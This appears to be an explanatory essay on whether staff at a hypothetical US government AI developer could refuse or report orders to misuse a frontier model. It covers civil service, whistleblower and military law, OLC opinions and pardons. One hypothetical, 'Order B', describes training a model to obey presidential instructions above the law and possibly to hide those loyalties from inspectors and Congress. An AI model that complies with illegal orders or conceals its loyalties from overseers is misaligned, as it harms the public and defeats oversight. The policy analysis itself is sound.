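# Refusing unlawful orders and reporting misuse inside a government AI developer

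## Who would work for a government AI developer, and how staff could object

A government AI developer is a federal body, or a company under federal control, that trains and operates a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. The United States does not have one, and Congress has passed no statute on whether the staff of such a developer could refuse or report an order to misuse the model. Whether they could, and whether that would stop the misuse, has to be worked out from the rules that already govern civil servants, intelligence staff, soldiers and contractors, many of which predate the technology by decades.

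The US government is some way from running an AI developer. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies in a 28 September interview with TIME, but said he "might" take stakes in those two. The chatbots on Pentagon computers are adapted commercial products, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. The closest thing to a federal AI programme, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, is a research platform for scientists that draws on companies for computing power and access to models.

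### The kinds of staff

What an engineer at a government AI developer could lawfully do about a bad order would depend mostly on who employs them and which hiring authority the employer used, and little on the work they do. Two people tuning the same model could therefore have quite different rights.

The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes three groups of civilian jobs in the executive branch. The competitive service is the ordinary civil service, which people enter through open competition. The excepted service covers positions for which a competitive examination is impracticable or another way of recruiting works better, and it has seven schedules, lettered A to G. The Senior Executive Service consists of top managers. Most engineers at a government AI developer would probably be in the competitive or excepted service, with a few senior executives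 above them.

Employees in the competitive service, and some in the excepted service, have a right to notice before the agency removes them and a right to appeal, but only after a qualifying period, usually one year in the competitive service and two in the excepted service. Most staff at a newly founded developer therefore could not appeal an ordinary firing at first, unless the developer hired them from other agencies.

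Protection against retaliation has no such waiting period. Section 2302 of Title 5 of the US Code prohibits certain personnel practices, such as firing someone for whistleblowing. It covers the competitive service, career members of the Senior Executive Service, and part of the excepted service. It doesn't cover jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", which also lack the main right of appeal. Political appointees in Schedules C and G hold jobs of that sort. They are at-will, which means that the agency can remove them without stating a cause, giving notice or facing an appeal. Most private employees are at-will too. The administration has also created Schedule Policy/Career, a category of career staff whom agencies can remove on the same terms. A lawyer could argue either way about whether someone who decides how a model should behave is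 making policy in the sense of the statute.

Intelligence employees are civilians, but section 2302 excludes the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies. Their staff have separate statutes and separate channels for reporting misuse, most of them internal. An intelligence agency is a plausible place to develop a government model because it has classified data and an interest in hacking. In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, at the head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will reach out to AI companies, public interest groups, religious organisations and others, which is very different from training a model. But a president who later wanted a government developer would already have an intelligence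 chief in charge of the subject.

Uniformed personnel are subject to military law. They must obey lawful orders, disobedience can be a crime, and they cannot simply quit. Few would train a frontier model, but many would use one. According to TechRadar, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million civilian and military staff already use GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial chatbots. A junior officer could easily receive an order to misuse a model before anyone who understood how the model worked heard about it.

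Contractor employees work for a company or university that has an agreement with the government, and they could well outnumber the civil servants. Contractors run sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories, so many of the scientists closest to the Genesis Mission are not federal employees. The Department's page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) advertises "the world's most powerful scientific platform", but the programme's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that funding limits what it can do. Around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry partners a further $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. An effort with that level of funding would keep using the industry's models and, to some extent, its staff.

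The government could also come to control a developer by buying a stake in it. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank. The holdings include about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the government veto some corporate decisions. None of the companies the article lists builds frontier models. Proposals for the AI companies vary widely in size. Axios' *Trump* (2026) mentions stakes of 1–5% as the version industry advocates prefer, compared with Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time 50% tax, which the companies would pay in stock. A 5% stake would give the government a share of the profits but very little say, while a 50% stake might give it control if the shares carried votes. In either case the engineers would remain employees of a private company, with a private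 employee's rights, even if their instructions in effect came from the White House.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) also advocate outright nationalisation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, hoping that public ownership would align the models with democratic values rather than corporate profits (this is Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator). Congress would decide whether the staff of a nationalised company became ordinary civil servants, and there is a discouraging precedent. When Congress moved airport screening from private firms to the new Transportation Security Administration in 2001, it let the agency's head set the screeners' terms of employment outside most civil service law. It did not extend the ordinary whistleblower statute to them until 2012.

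Agencies also bring in technologists under special or fixed-term authorities, because normal federal hiring is slow and pays badly by industry standards. The Pentagon, for instance, can appoint "highly qualified experts" for up to five years, and universities can lend researchers to agencies for a couple of years at a time while keeping them on the payroll. These would be some of the people who best understood the model, but an agency that disliked what one of them said could often just let the term run out, and retaliation is harder to prove when nobody has been fired.

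### Where a complaint goes

Three institutions come up whenever a federal employee objects to something, and their names give little away.

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) receives federal whistleblowers' disclosures and investigates retaliation against them. It is separate from the special counsels whom the Justice Department appoints for politically sensitive criminal investigations. When an employee sends OSC credible evidence of serious wrongdoing, it can require the head of the agency to investigate and report back. When an employee complains of a prohibited personnel practice, OSC itself investigates the complaint and presses the agency to correct any violation.

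If the agency will not, OSC can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which works much like a court for federal employment. One of its judges hears the evidence, and a board of up to three members reviews the decision. It also hears employees' own appeals against removal. The MSPB can order an agency to give someone back a job and lost pay. Its business is the employee's treatment, however, and it has no general power to cancel the order that the employee objected to. (President Trump removed the Special Counsel and a member of the MSPB in 2025, so the independence of both bodies is itself in doubt.)

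An inspector general is an official within an agency who investigates its waste, abuse and illegality, with a staff of auditors and investigators and a right of access to the agency's records. Inspectors general report to the head of the agency and to Congress. They can expose a misuse, recommend that it end, and refer a crime to prosecutors, but they cannot order the agency to stop. An inquiry takes months, and a frontier model misused to sort people's records would do most of the damage in that time.

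### Four ways to object

Refusing means declining to carry out the order while staying in the job. Congress protects a refusal only when obeying would have meant breaking the law. A refusal does not by itself cancel the order, and a supervisor can give it to someone else, who may not know that a colleague has already refused.

Reporting inside government means taking the order to someone with official authority to investigate it, such as a superior, an inspector general, OSC or a committee of Congress. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids punishing the employee for making it, which depends on what the report contains, who receives it and what type of job the employee holds. The recipients might be able to stop the order, but the work can continue while they consider the report, and the employee who made it may be the one doing the work.

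Disclosing to the public means going to a journalist or publishing the facts directly. A civil servant who reveals unclassified information that no law keeps secret may still have legal protection. Revealing classified information can be a crime, and much of what matters about a model inside an intelligence agency would presumably be classified. Staff who no longer trust the official channels turn to publicity because it is the fastest way to reach courts, voters and the rest of Congress.

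Civilian staff, at least, can resign without having to show that an order was unlawful or even unwise. But a resignation on its own doesn't tell anyone about the misuse, the duty to keep classified information secret continues after the job ends, and the person loses the access that made them useful as a witness. How much a resignation hurts the employer depends on how hard the person is to replace.

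Staff can combine these acts. An engineer might refuse an order, report it the same afternoon and resign a month later, and the law would judge each step separately. Whistleblower law protects people who speak up or openly decline, but not those who secretly do the work badly or plant a flaw in the model for their superiors to discover later, however good their reasons.

For now, the company that built a model can also object to how the government uses it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and that decision ended up in court. TechRadar noted that Google and OpenAI allow the Pentagon to use their models for "any lawful government purpose". A government-owned developer would have no outside supplier to set such terms, so any objection would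 have to come from individuals.

### Two orders

Two invented orders make it possible to test the law. They differ in how plainly existing law forbids them.

**Order A.** *Run the model over government records on the president's political opponents and build a list of people to target.* The staff receive no statute, warrant or court order that would authorise the search. Several of them would have to act to connect the model to tax, travel and benefits databases held by separate agencies, write the instructions, check the names it produces and deliver the list. Order A clearly breaks existing law, including the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits what agencies may do with records on individuals. It is an unlawful order in the strict sense, meaning one that staff could carry out only by breaking a statute, a regulation or the Constitution. Some of the staff involved might not recognise this,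 because an engineer whose whole task is to link two databases may never hear what the link is for.

**Order B.** *Train the model to put the president's instructions above the law.* Staff write examples in which the president asks for something illegal and the model complies, reward the model during training for similar answers, and then test whether it also complies in new situations. They don't look at anyone's records, and no citizen is worse off when the training ends. No statute plainly forbids this work, because Congress has not legislated on what priorities an agency may train into a model. It is therefore arguable whether Order B is unlawful, and an engineer who refuses it takes a much larger legal risk than one who refuses Order A.

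Yet Order B may well be more dangerous than Order A. Order A needs perhaps a dozen people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. A model trained under Order B could do most of their work and would not refuse. The promise to use a model only for "any lawful government purpose" would rule out Order A but quite possibly allow Order B.

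## What makes an order unlawful, and who decides

An order is unlawful, as defined above, if staff cannot carry it out without breaking a statute, a regulation or the Constitution. A supervisor who tells staff to find out who leaked a set of test results has given a lawful order, because there are lawful ways to investigate a leak. An order to find the leaker by reading a journalist's email without a warrant is unlawful. An engineer who receives a vague instruction that sounds sinister is usually safer asking for it in writing, or carrying it out lawfully, than refusing it.

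This definition is close to the one Congress wrote for civil servants. Section 2302 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code protects an employee who refuses an order that "would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". The order must require the employee to commit the violation personally, so it isn't enough that the order is part of a bad plan or that somebody else will use the results to break the law.

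A bad order is not necessarily unlawful. Giving an untested model to every federal office would be unwise. Many people would think it unethical to train a model to flatter the president. Removing the safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen could get people killed. These orders are unlawful only if a particular law forbids them, and Congress has passed very few laws on how an agency should build a model.

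Congress protected reporting more broadly than refusal. Besides illegality, employees can report serious mismanagement or waste, officials who abuse their authority, and any "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". So an engineer whose manager tells her to remove the pathogen safeguards might have a protected right to report the order but no protected right to refuse it. She would have to keep doing the work or resign while somebody considered her report.

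### Disagreements about policy

When Congress strengthened the Whistleblower Protection Act in 2012, it excluded communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority" from the disclosures the Act protects. Discretionary authority is the power to choose among lawful options. At a government AI developer, it would cover decisions about which models to train, how much computing power to use for safety tests, and who may use the finished system. Without the exclusion, every dispute over a choice that some staff dislike could become a retaliation case.

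Suppose an engineer writes to a congressional committee that her agency should spend less on hacking tools and more on testing. The Act won't protect her if her manager demotes her for it, because she is complaining about policy. If she instead reports that the agency skipped a test that a statute requires, the exclusion doesn't apply, because she is reporting a violation of law. It also doesn't apply if she reasonably believes that the decision shows one of the other kinds of wrongdoing, such as an abuse of authority, even if the policy itself is lawful.

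Her belief is reasonable if a "disinterested observer", knowing what she knew or could readily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion, even if that conclusion is wrong. The text of the refusal clause makes no such allowance for honest mistakes, which is one reason it matters so much who decides what the law is.

### Who decides inside the executive branch

An engineer who doubts an order will usually take it to her agency's lawyers. If the question is important, or agencies disagree about it, the lawyers may send it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department whose head is a presidential appointee. The Attorney General has delegated to OLC the job of giving legal advice to the President and the agencies. *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* describes the office's core function as providing "controlling advice to Executive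 Branch officials", meaning advice that they have to follow. Dawn Johnsen, a former acting head of the office, told senators that by regulation and tradition its legal interpretations bind the executive branch unless the Attorney General or the President overrules them. OLC does not advise Congress, the courts or private citizens.

Opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had long bound officials. In February 2025 President Trump turned this practice into an explicit rule for staff and extended it to his own legal opinions, without requiring any lawyer to agree with them. His Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), is mostly about bringing independent regulators under White House supervision, but section 7 makes the President's and the Attorney General's opinions on questions of law "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their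 official duties". It also forbids employees to advance a contrary reading "as the position of the United States" without permission.

The executive order binds only "employees" as the civil service statutes define them, which leaves out soldiers and contractors' staff but includes most of the officials who instruct them. It applies only where the President or the Attorney General has given an opinion. The President also directed agencies to implement it "consistent with applicable law", and he could not repeal section 2302 by executive order in any case. An employee who refuses a truly unlawful instruction therefore keeps her statutory protection, whatever the President thinks of that instruction.

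Section 7 makes refusing an order harder than reporting it. An engineer who tells an inspector general that an order looks illegal is giving her own view, and isn't claiming to speak for the United States. But declining to do the work is conduct in her official duties, where the controlling opinion applies. If the agency then fires her, her appeal would go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, where the people hearing it are federal employees too. Read literally, section 7 would require them to accept the Attorney General's view of whether the order was lawful, which is what she is disputing.

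Federal judges don't have to follow the opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), and since 2024 the Supreme Court has told them to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. But a court can rule only when someone brings a case, usually after the event, and that person has to show an injury. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. People on a secret list would have the same difficulty proving that they had been injured.

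### Two opinions that cleared contested conduct

On 1 August 2002 lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gave the White House a memo on the federal crime of torture. They argued that physical pain counted as torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death, and that Congress could not restrict interrogations the President ordered as commander-in-chief. In a second memo that day they cleared the CIA to use ten techniques on a prisoner, including waterboarding. The first memo leaked in 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, who by then ran OLC, withdrew it. The CIA had already waterboarded three men by that time. Mittal (2015) recalls that the affair led some people to question whether the office could withstand political pressure. Nineteen former OLC lawyers responded by drawing up ten principles for the office, which Johnsen (2007) urged every later administration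 to adopt or improve on.

The more recent case is the US military's destruction of boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific since 2 September 2025. The administration maintains that the boats carry drugs and that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. The strikes had killed 234 people by the end of September 2026, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, is suing for the release of the OLC opinion that justifies the strikes. Just Security, a national security law site, published an assessment that the strikes lack a legal basis and noted that a remarkable number of former government lawyers from both parties agree.

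The opinion is secret, so the public knows about it only from leaks and from members of Congress who have read it. It is dated 5 September, three days after the first strike, and seems to record a conclusion that lawyers from several agencies had already reached, according to the ACLU's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, spent an hour reading the 48- or 49-page opinion and told the Council on Foreign Relations that he still found the rationale "profoundly questionable, at best". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* presents two arguments in defense of the strikes. One is that traffickers intend harm because they want to create addicts. The other, apparently used in the opinion, is that cocaine and fentanyl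 are akin to chemical weapons.

Secrecy would matter at least as much at an AI developer. On 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer ordered the government to show him the legal opinion on the boat strikes. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) quotes him as saying that a commander could "rigorously follow" the guidance without having seen it, if someone had passed on its conclusions. Engineers might similarly hear that the lawyers had approved a project and have no way to check what the lawyers had been told about the model.

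The case also shows how slowly courts move. The ACLU and its allies sued in December 2025, and only over whether the public may read the opinion. The judge rejected two of the government's three claims of privilege. In late October he gave the government another 14 days to tell him in confidence who had consulted the document, according to ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026). He was still weighing the remaining claim, that the opinion is confidential advice to the President, when CBS News mentioned it in *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. The strikes continued in the meantime. Other lawsuits, including one by the families of two men from Trinidad, concern whether the strikes are lawful.

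### Why an opinion weakens the motive to refuse

People refuse illegal orders partly out of conscience and partly from fear of prison. An OLC opinion removes most of that fear. Goldsmith argues in Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* that OLC has something close to a power of advance pardon, because its advice that an action complies with criminal law in effect guarantees that a later administration won't prosecute.

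People who rely on Justice Department legal advice are hard to prosecute, partly because the same department would have to bring the charges. Courts are also reluctant to let the government convict people for doing what a responsible official told them was legal. And many crimes require a guilty state of mind, which is hard to prove when the defendant relied on the department's advice. The aftermath of the interrogation memos supports Goldsmith's view. In 2009 the Obama administration, which had repudiated the memos, announced that it would not prosecute interrogators who had stayed within the legal advice in good faith. A criminal inquiry into cases that went beyond the advice ended in 2012 without charges.

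OLC's boat-strike opinion reportedly claims outright that personnel who take part are immune from prosecution (The Intercept, 2025). Himes, in remarks that the ACLU quotes in its brief, said that an opinion of this kind "feels sufficient to tick the box for military officers", and that an officer who took his doubts up the chain of command would soon reach the people who had issued it. Brad Wendel, in *Golden Shields*, imagines a drone operator worrying about a murder charge, and sees the opinion as the answer to that worry. He also suggests that the admiral in charge of the region may have resigned over doubts about legality, so an opinion may not settle every officer's conscience.

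Before the opinion is issued, an engineer who obeys the order might be committing a crime, and she might have a right to refuse. Once it is issued, obeying is safe in practice, but refusing means defying the official reading of the law and risking her job.

An Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) opinion protects people only for what the lawyers approved, on the facts they were given. OLC's opinion on the January 2026 raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, relied on briefings about the plan. It also included a warning that lawful authority for the operation would not make every use of force in it lawful, according to the Independent's *US releases legal memo citing justifications for Maduro's capture*. If an engineer knows that the lawyers wrongly believe, for example, that a human reviews every name a model produces, she can tell them. That might get the opinion withdrawn, which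 would achieve more than a refusal. An opinion also does not bind state prosecutors or foreign courts, and military courts do not accept obedience as a defence when an order was manifestly unlawful.

### One reading of the law or many

There is a good case for having one office settle these questions. The constitutional argument, set out in Trump's order, is that the Constitution gives all executive power to a president whom voters can remove, so officials who use that power should answer to him. The government also has more than two million civilian employees, and if each acted on their own reading of the law, the same statute would be applied differently in different offices. Staff could also block lawful policies they disliked by calling them illegal. And a central lawyer can refuse a president far more effectively than an engineer can. In March 2004 the Justice Department, on the advice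 of Goldsmith's OLC, refused to certify part of a secret surveillance programme at the National Security Agency. President Bush renewed the programme anyway, but changed it once senior officials prepared to resign.

The objection is that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has one client, who can fire its head. OLC often works in secret, with nobody arguing the other side, and many of its opinions never reach a court. Its opinions also build on each other. *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn't constrained by US or international law* (Bertrand and Cohen, 2026) reports that the opinion on the Maduro raid started from a 1989 OLC opinion on the president's power to have people seized abroad. *Weaponizing the Office of Legal Counsel* (Berman, 2021) argues that OLC's opinions on the separation of powers enlarge the executive's powers at the expense of Congress, as well as describing the executive's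 view of the law.

I think the objection is stronger when the order comes from the President, as both example orders would. A uniform reading of the tax code or environmental rules is worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. But when the question is whether a law restrains the President, letting him or his appointee give the controlling answer largely defeats the law's purpose.

### Order A

Order A, the instruction to search government records for the president's political opponents, breaks several laws. Under the Privacy Act, an agency generally cannot pass on a person's records without their written consent unless a listed exception applies. It also cannot keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute, the person concerned or an authorised law-enforcement activity permits it. Tax returns have stronger protection. Disclosing them without authority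 is a felony, and it is a separate crime for the president or White House staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular person.

Surveillance law would apply if staff fed the model intercepted calls or messages, because it is a crime for officials to carry out electronic surveillance that no statute authorises. That law may not cover records that the government already holds lawfully, which are most of what Order A calls for. Agencies may also spend money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it, and no appropriation is likely to cover a list of the president's opponents. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for their politics, and anyone who wilfully deprives someone of a constitutional right while acting as an official commits a crime.

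The privacy statutes restrict passing tax or travel records from one agency to another, so even an engineer who only links two databases can ask which exception applies without knowing what the resulting list is for.

The White House would have two obvious ways to get Order A cleared. The likelier one is to describe the opponents as suspects and rely on the exceptions for law enforcement. The other is for OLC to conclude that the statutes cannot constitutionally bind the president in such a matter. OLC has already declared one oversight law, the Presidential Records Act, unconstitutional, according to Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama*. Order A would still be unlawful even if OLC cleared it, and a court could eventually rule that it was, but until then staff would be working under a controlling opinion that it was lawful.

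### Order B

Staff would find few statutes to rely on against Order B, the instruction to train the model to put the president's instructions above the law. The training uses nobody's records, so the Privacy Act has little to apply to, and nobody intercepts any communications. The rule on spending would help only if Congress had funded the developer for a narrow purpose, such as medical research. A general appropriation for AI development would probably cover the work. The Constitution requires the president, not the engineer, to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Employees swear to support and defend the Constitution, but the oath does not list acts they must refuse. Charges of conspiracy or of aiding a crime would normally require a particular crime, which doesn't exist while the training is going on.

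Order B could become unlawful depending on its details. If managers told staff to make the model hide its loyalties from inspectors or Congress, the statutes on false statements and obstruction might apply. An engineer has reason to watch for such an instruction, because it might be the only part of the project she could lawfully refuse.

She could still try to report the rest as an abuse of authority. The agency would answer that a model's priorities are a policy decision within its discretion, and she would have to show that a disinterested observer could see more than a policy decision. I think one could, but no court has considered anything similar.

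A government lawyer could also argue that Order B asks no more of the model than of the staff who train it, since Executive Order 14215 already requires federal employees to treat the President's opinions on the law as controlling. But the executive order covers opinions about what the law means, while Order B covers any instruction. Order B would also train the model not to refuse, whereas section 2302 leaves human employees a right to do so. These differences are a good argument against giving the order, but an engineer who made that argument still couldn't name a law she would break by obeying.

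## When staff are obliged to refuse

Civil service law sometimes allows an employee to refuse an order, while military law can require it. A service member can go to prison for obeying an unlawful order or for refusing a lawful one. The military rules would matter to a government AI developer because the Defense Department is one of the likelier places to house it.

### Obedience and its limits in military law

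Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, makes it a crime to wilfully disobey the "lawful command" of a superior commissioned officer. A court-martial, the military's criminal court, can punish the offence with death in wartime and with any punishment short of death otherwise, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Willfully disobeying superior commissioned officer* (2024). Article 92 covers other lawful orders and standing regulations. A service member who knows about such an order and fails to carry it out violates Article 92, even without openly defying it.

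Both articles punish only disobedience to lawful orders, and neither states a duty to refuse unlawful ones. That duty follows from the rest of criminal law. A soldier who shoots a prisoner commits murder, and his orders may not excuse him, so he has to refuse.

The Manual for Courts-Martial, the President's rulebook for military trials, puts most of the risk of refusing an order on the subordinate. Military courts infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, unless it is "a patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime". At trial, the judge decides whether the order was lawful, and the panel (the military equivalent of a jury) must accept that ruling. Conscience or religion does not excuse a soldier who disobeys a lawful order.

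Under Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), a soldier can plead that he was acting under orders unless he knew that the order was unlawful, or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lawyers usually call such an order manifestly unlawful.

Many unlawful orders are not manifestly unlawful, and a soldier who obeys one has a defence. If he refuses, he commits no offence provided a judge later agrees that the order was unlawful. But he can't get a ruling beforehand, so obeying is the safer choice whenever he is in real doubt.

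### A soldier who obeyed and a soldier who refused

In March 1968, Lieutenant William Calley led a platoon into the Vietnamese village of My Lai, where American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people. He testified that his captain had ordered him to kill everyone there, which the captain denied. In 1971 a court-martial convicted him of murdering at least 22 civilians. An Army appeals court upheld the verdict in February 1973 and found the judge's instructions on obedience entirely correct. It added that the panel would have had ample evidence to conclude that Calley had invented the order, according to *The Defense of Superior Orders*, a law review article.

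The highest military court also upheld the conviction, but one of its three judges objected in a separate opinion in *United States v. Calley* that the standard allowed courts to convict soldiers who themselves lacked ordinary sense and understanding. He thought that most authorities favoured a more generous defence. In a Gallup poll reprinted in the law review article, 79% of respondents disapproved of the verdict and 9% approved.

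Specialist Michael New, an Army medic stationed in Germany, made the opposite mistake. In 1995, as his unit prepared to join a United Nations mission in Macedonia, he refused to wear the UN's cap and shoulder patch because he believed that the mission and the uniform were illegal. According to the Army appeals court's opinion in *United States v. New*, the judge ruled that both were legal and barred New from offering the panel evidence against President Clinton's legal justification for the mission. New could still raise defences such as mistake. The court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge.

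The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld the conviction in 2001. Its opinion quotes an argument over one member of the court-martial panel, a colonel who had sent one of his own captains on the same mission. The prosecutor saw no problem, saying, "Soldiers obey orders. That's the general rule."

New lost even though he had time to think, a clear objection and lawyers to argue it. An engineer in uniform who refused to run a query because she thought it broke the Privacy Act would face the same procedure. Her sincerity wouldn't help her if the judge found an exception in the Act that she had missed.

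### The 2025 video

On 18 November 2025 six Democrats in Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, posted a 90-second video reminding serving personnel of these rules. Bowden, in *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's plan to punish Mark Kelly*, quotes them as saying that "no one" in the armed forces or the intelligence community has to "carry out orders that violate the law". The speakers said both that troops "can" refuse illegal orders and that they "must", according to Kiowa County Press' *Just follow orders or obey the law?* A soldier can refuse any order that really is unlawful, but is obliged to refuse only if obeying would make him guilty of a crime.

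President Trump accused the six of sedition and posted about hanging them. Prosecutors sought an indictment, but a grand jury in Washington refused on 10 February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pursued only Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. He said Kelly was the only one of the six who had formally retired from the military and remained under the Pentagon's jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. On 5 January Hegseth censured Kelly for having "counseled disobedience" and began proceedings that could have reduced his retirement rank and pay.

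Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked both the censure and the proceedings. According to Rizzo's summary of the ruling in *Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*, courts let the military punish serving troops for insubordinate speech, but no federal court had ever applied those limits on speech to retirees.

Hegseth's appeal relies mainly on *Parker v. Levy*, a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the imprisonment of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam. At the hearing on 7 May, two of the three judges seemed unconvinced that Kelly's case was similar, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). The government's lawyer accepted that an instructor at West Point or the Naval Academy could properly teach that troops need not follow illegal orders. He argued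 that Kelly's remarks as a whole showed an intent to encourage disobedience, according to Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised 'disobedience' to service members argued*. One judge suggested that the court could rule for Kelly without settling how freely retirees may speak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

The appeal was still going on in mid-November 2026, according to *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*. The House shelved articles of impeachment against Hegseth on 10 November, including one that accused him of retaliating against Kelly.

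The judges have been deciding what a retired officer may say, and neither side disputes that troops may refuse illegal orders. Neither the video nor Hegseth's letter named an order that troops ought to refuse, so the case doesn't help a soldier recognise an illegal one. It does affect how soldiers might hear about the rule, because a retired officer with a civilian job at a government AI developer might hesitate to advise younger colleagues, and Leon's ruling doesn't protect anyone on active duty.

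### Whether troops understand the duty

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty troops between 13 and 30 June 2025, before the video appeared. It found that 9% said they would "obey any order", another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. The researchers' Air Force Times article, *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), takes its title from the remaining 80%. That count is slightly generous because it seems to include the 8% who wrote about immoral orders, and an order can be immoral without being unlawful.

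Fewer troops said they would disobey an unlawful order than could describe the duty to do so. Depending on the scenario, between a third and a half said they would disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. When asked about the nuclear order straight away, 69% said they would obey it, compared with 56% of those who first had to comment on the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Reminding respondents that shooting civilians violates international law raised the share who said they would disobey by eight percentage points.

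So a short reminder changes answers, and a developer could easily give its staff one. The reminder is much less certain to change what they do months later, with a superior waiting. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls the question of whether troops would actually disobey "murkier" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

In the survey, troops' most common example of an illegal order was harming civilians, which 26% gave without prompting. More respondents relied on international law than on US law to recognise an illegal order. International law is a reasonably good guide when the order is to commit a massacre, but it is very little help when the order is to search tax records.

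### Civilians and the criminal law

Civil servants and commissioned officers swear the same oath to the Constitution, set out in 5 U.S.C. 3331. Enlisted troops also swear to obey the President and the officers above them, but civil servants don't. A civil servant who refuses a lawful order can lose her job, subject to any protection the civil service statutes give her, but she won't go to prison for it.

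No general statute requires a civilian employee to refuse an unlawful order, and the oath of office carries no penalty for obeying one. In practice, the employee's duty to refuse is the duty everyone has not to commit crimes, so it covers only orders that would require a crime.

The obligation to refuse is fairly wide for Order A, the search for the President's opponents, although the penalties differ greatly. An official who violates someone's constitutional rights normally commits a misdemeanour, while people who conspire to do so risk up to ten years in prison. Unauthorised wiretapping and unlawful disclosure of a tax return each carry up to five years. An employee who wilfully discloses records in violation of the Privacy Act faces a fine of up to $5,000 but no prison sentence.

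Congress has occasionally gone further. If the White House asks an Internal Revenue Service employee to audit a particular person, the employee must report the request to the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, and failing to do so is a crime. No such rule exists for people who work on AI models.

A superior's order is a poor defence for a civilian. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship, although he had followed the Adams administration's instructions. Congress had authorised captains to stop only ships sailing to French ports, and this ship was coming from one.

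A case from the Nixon years is closer to Order A. In 1971 a White House team broke into a psychiatrist's office to find damaging material on his patient Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. A jury convicted John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's top advisers, of conspiring to violate the psychiatrist's rights, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1976. On the same day the court overturned the convictions of two of the burglars, ruling that the trial judge should have let them argue that they reasonably believed the White House official who recruited them had the authority to approve the break-in.

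An engineer could try the burglars' argument, especially if the Justice Department had issued an opinion clearing the work. Without one, her position would be weaker than theirs, because she could have asked her agency's lawyers.

### Pardons

The President can pardon any federal crime, including one tried by court-martial. He can do so before anyone is charged, but not before the crime is committed. Nothing stops him, however, from telling staff in advance that he will pardon them. In 2019 several news organisations reported that Trump had told the head of the border agency he would pardon him if he went to jail for blocking asylum seekers. The Department of Homeland Security denied that the President had asked him to do anything illegal.

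Presidents have also helped troops convicted at court-martial of killing civilians. Nixon had Calley moved from a military jail to house arrest within days of the verdict, and Calley spent most of the next three years in his own quarters. In 2019 Trump pardoned Clint Lorance, an Army lieutenant who had served six years of a 19-year sentence for ordering his men to fire on unarmed Afghans.

A president can pardon an engineer he doesn't know. Trump's clemency for the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 covered roughly 1,500 people, most of whom he had presumably never heard of. A president can also pardon everyone on a project in one document on his last day in office, before a successor can bring charges.

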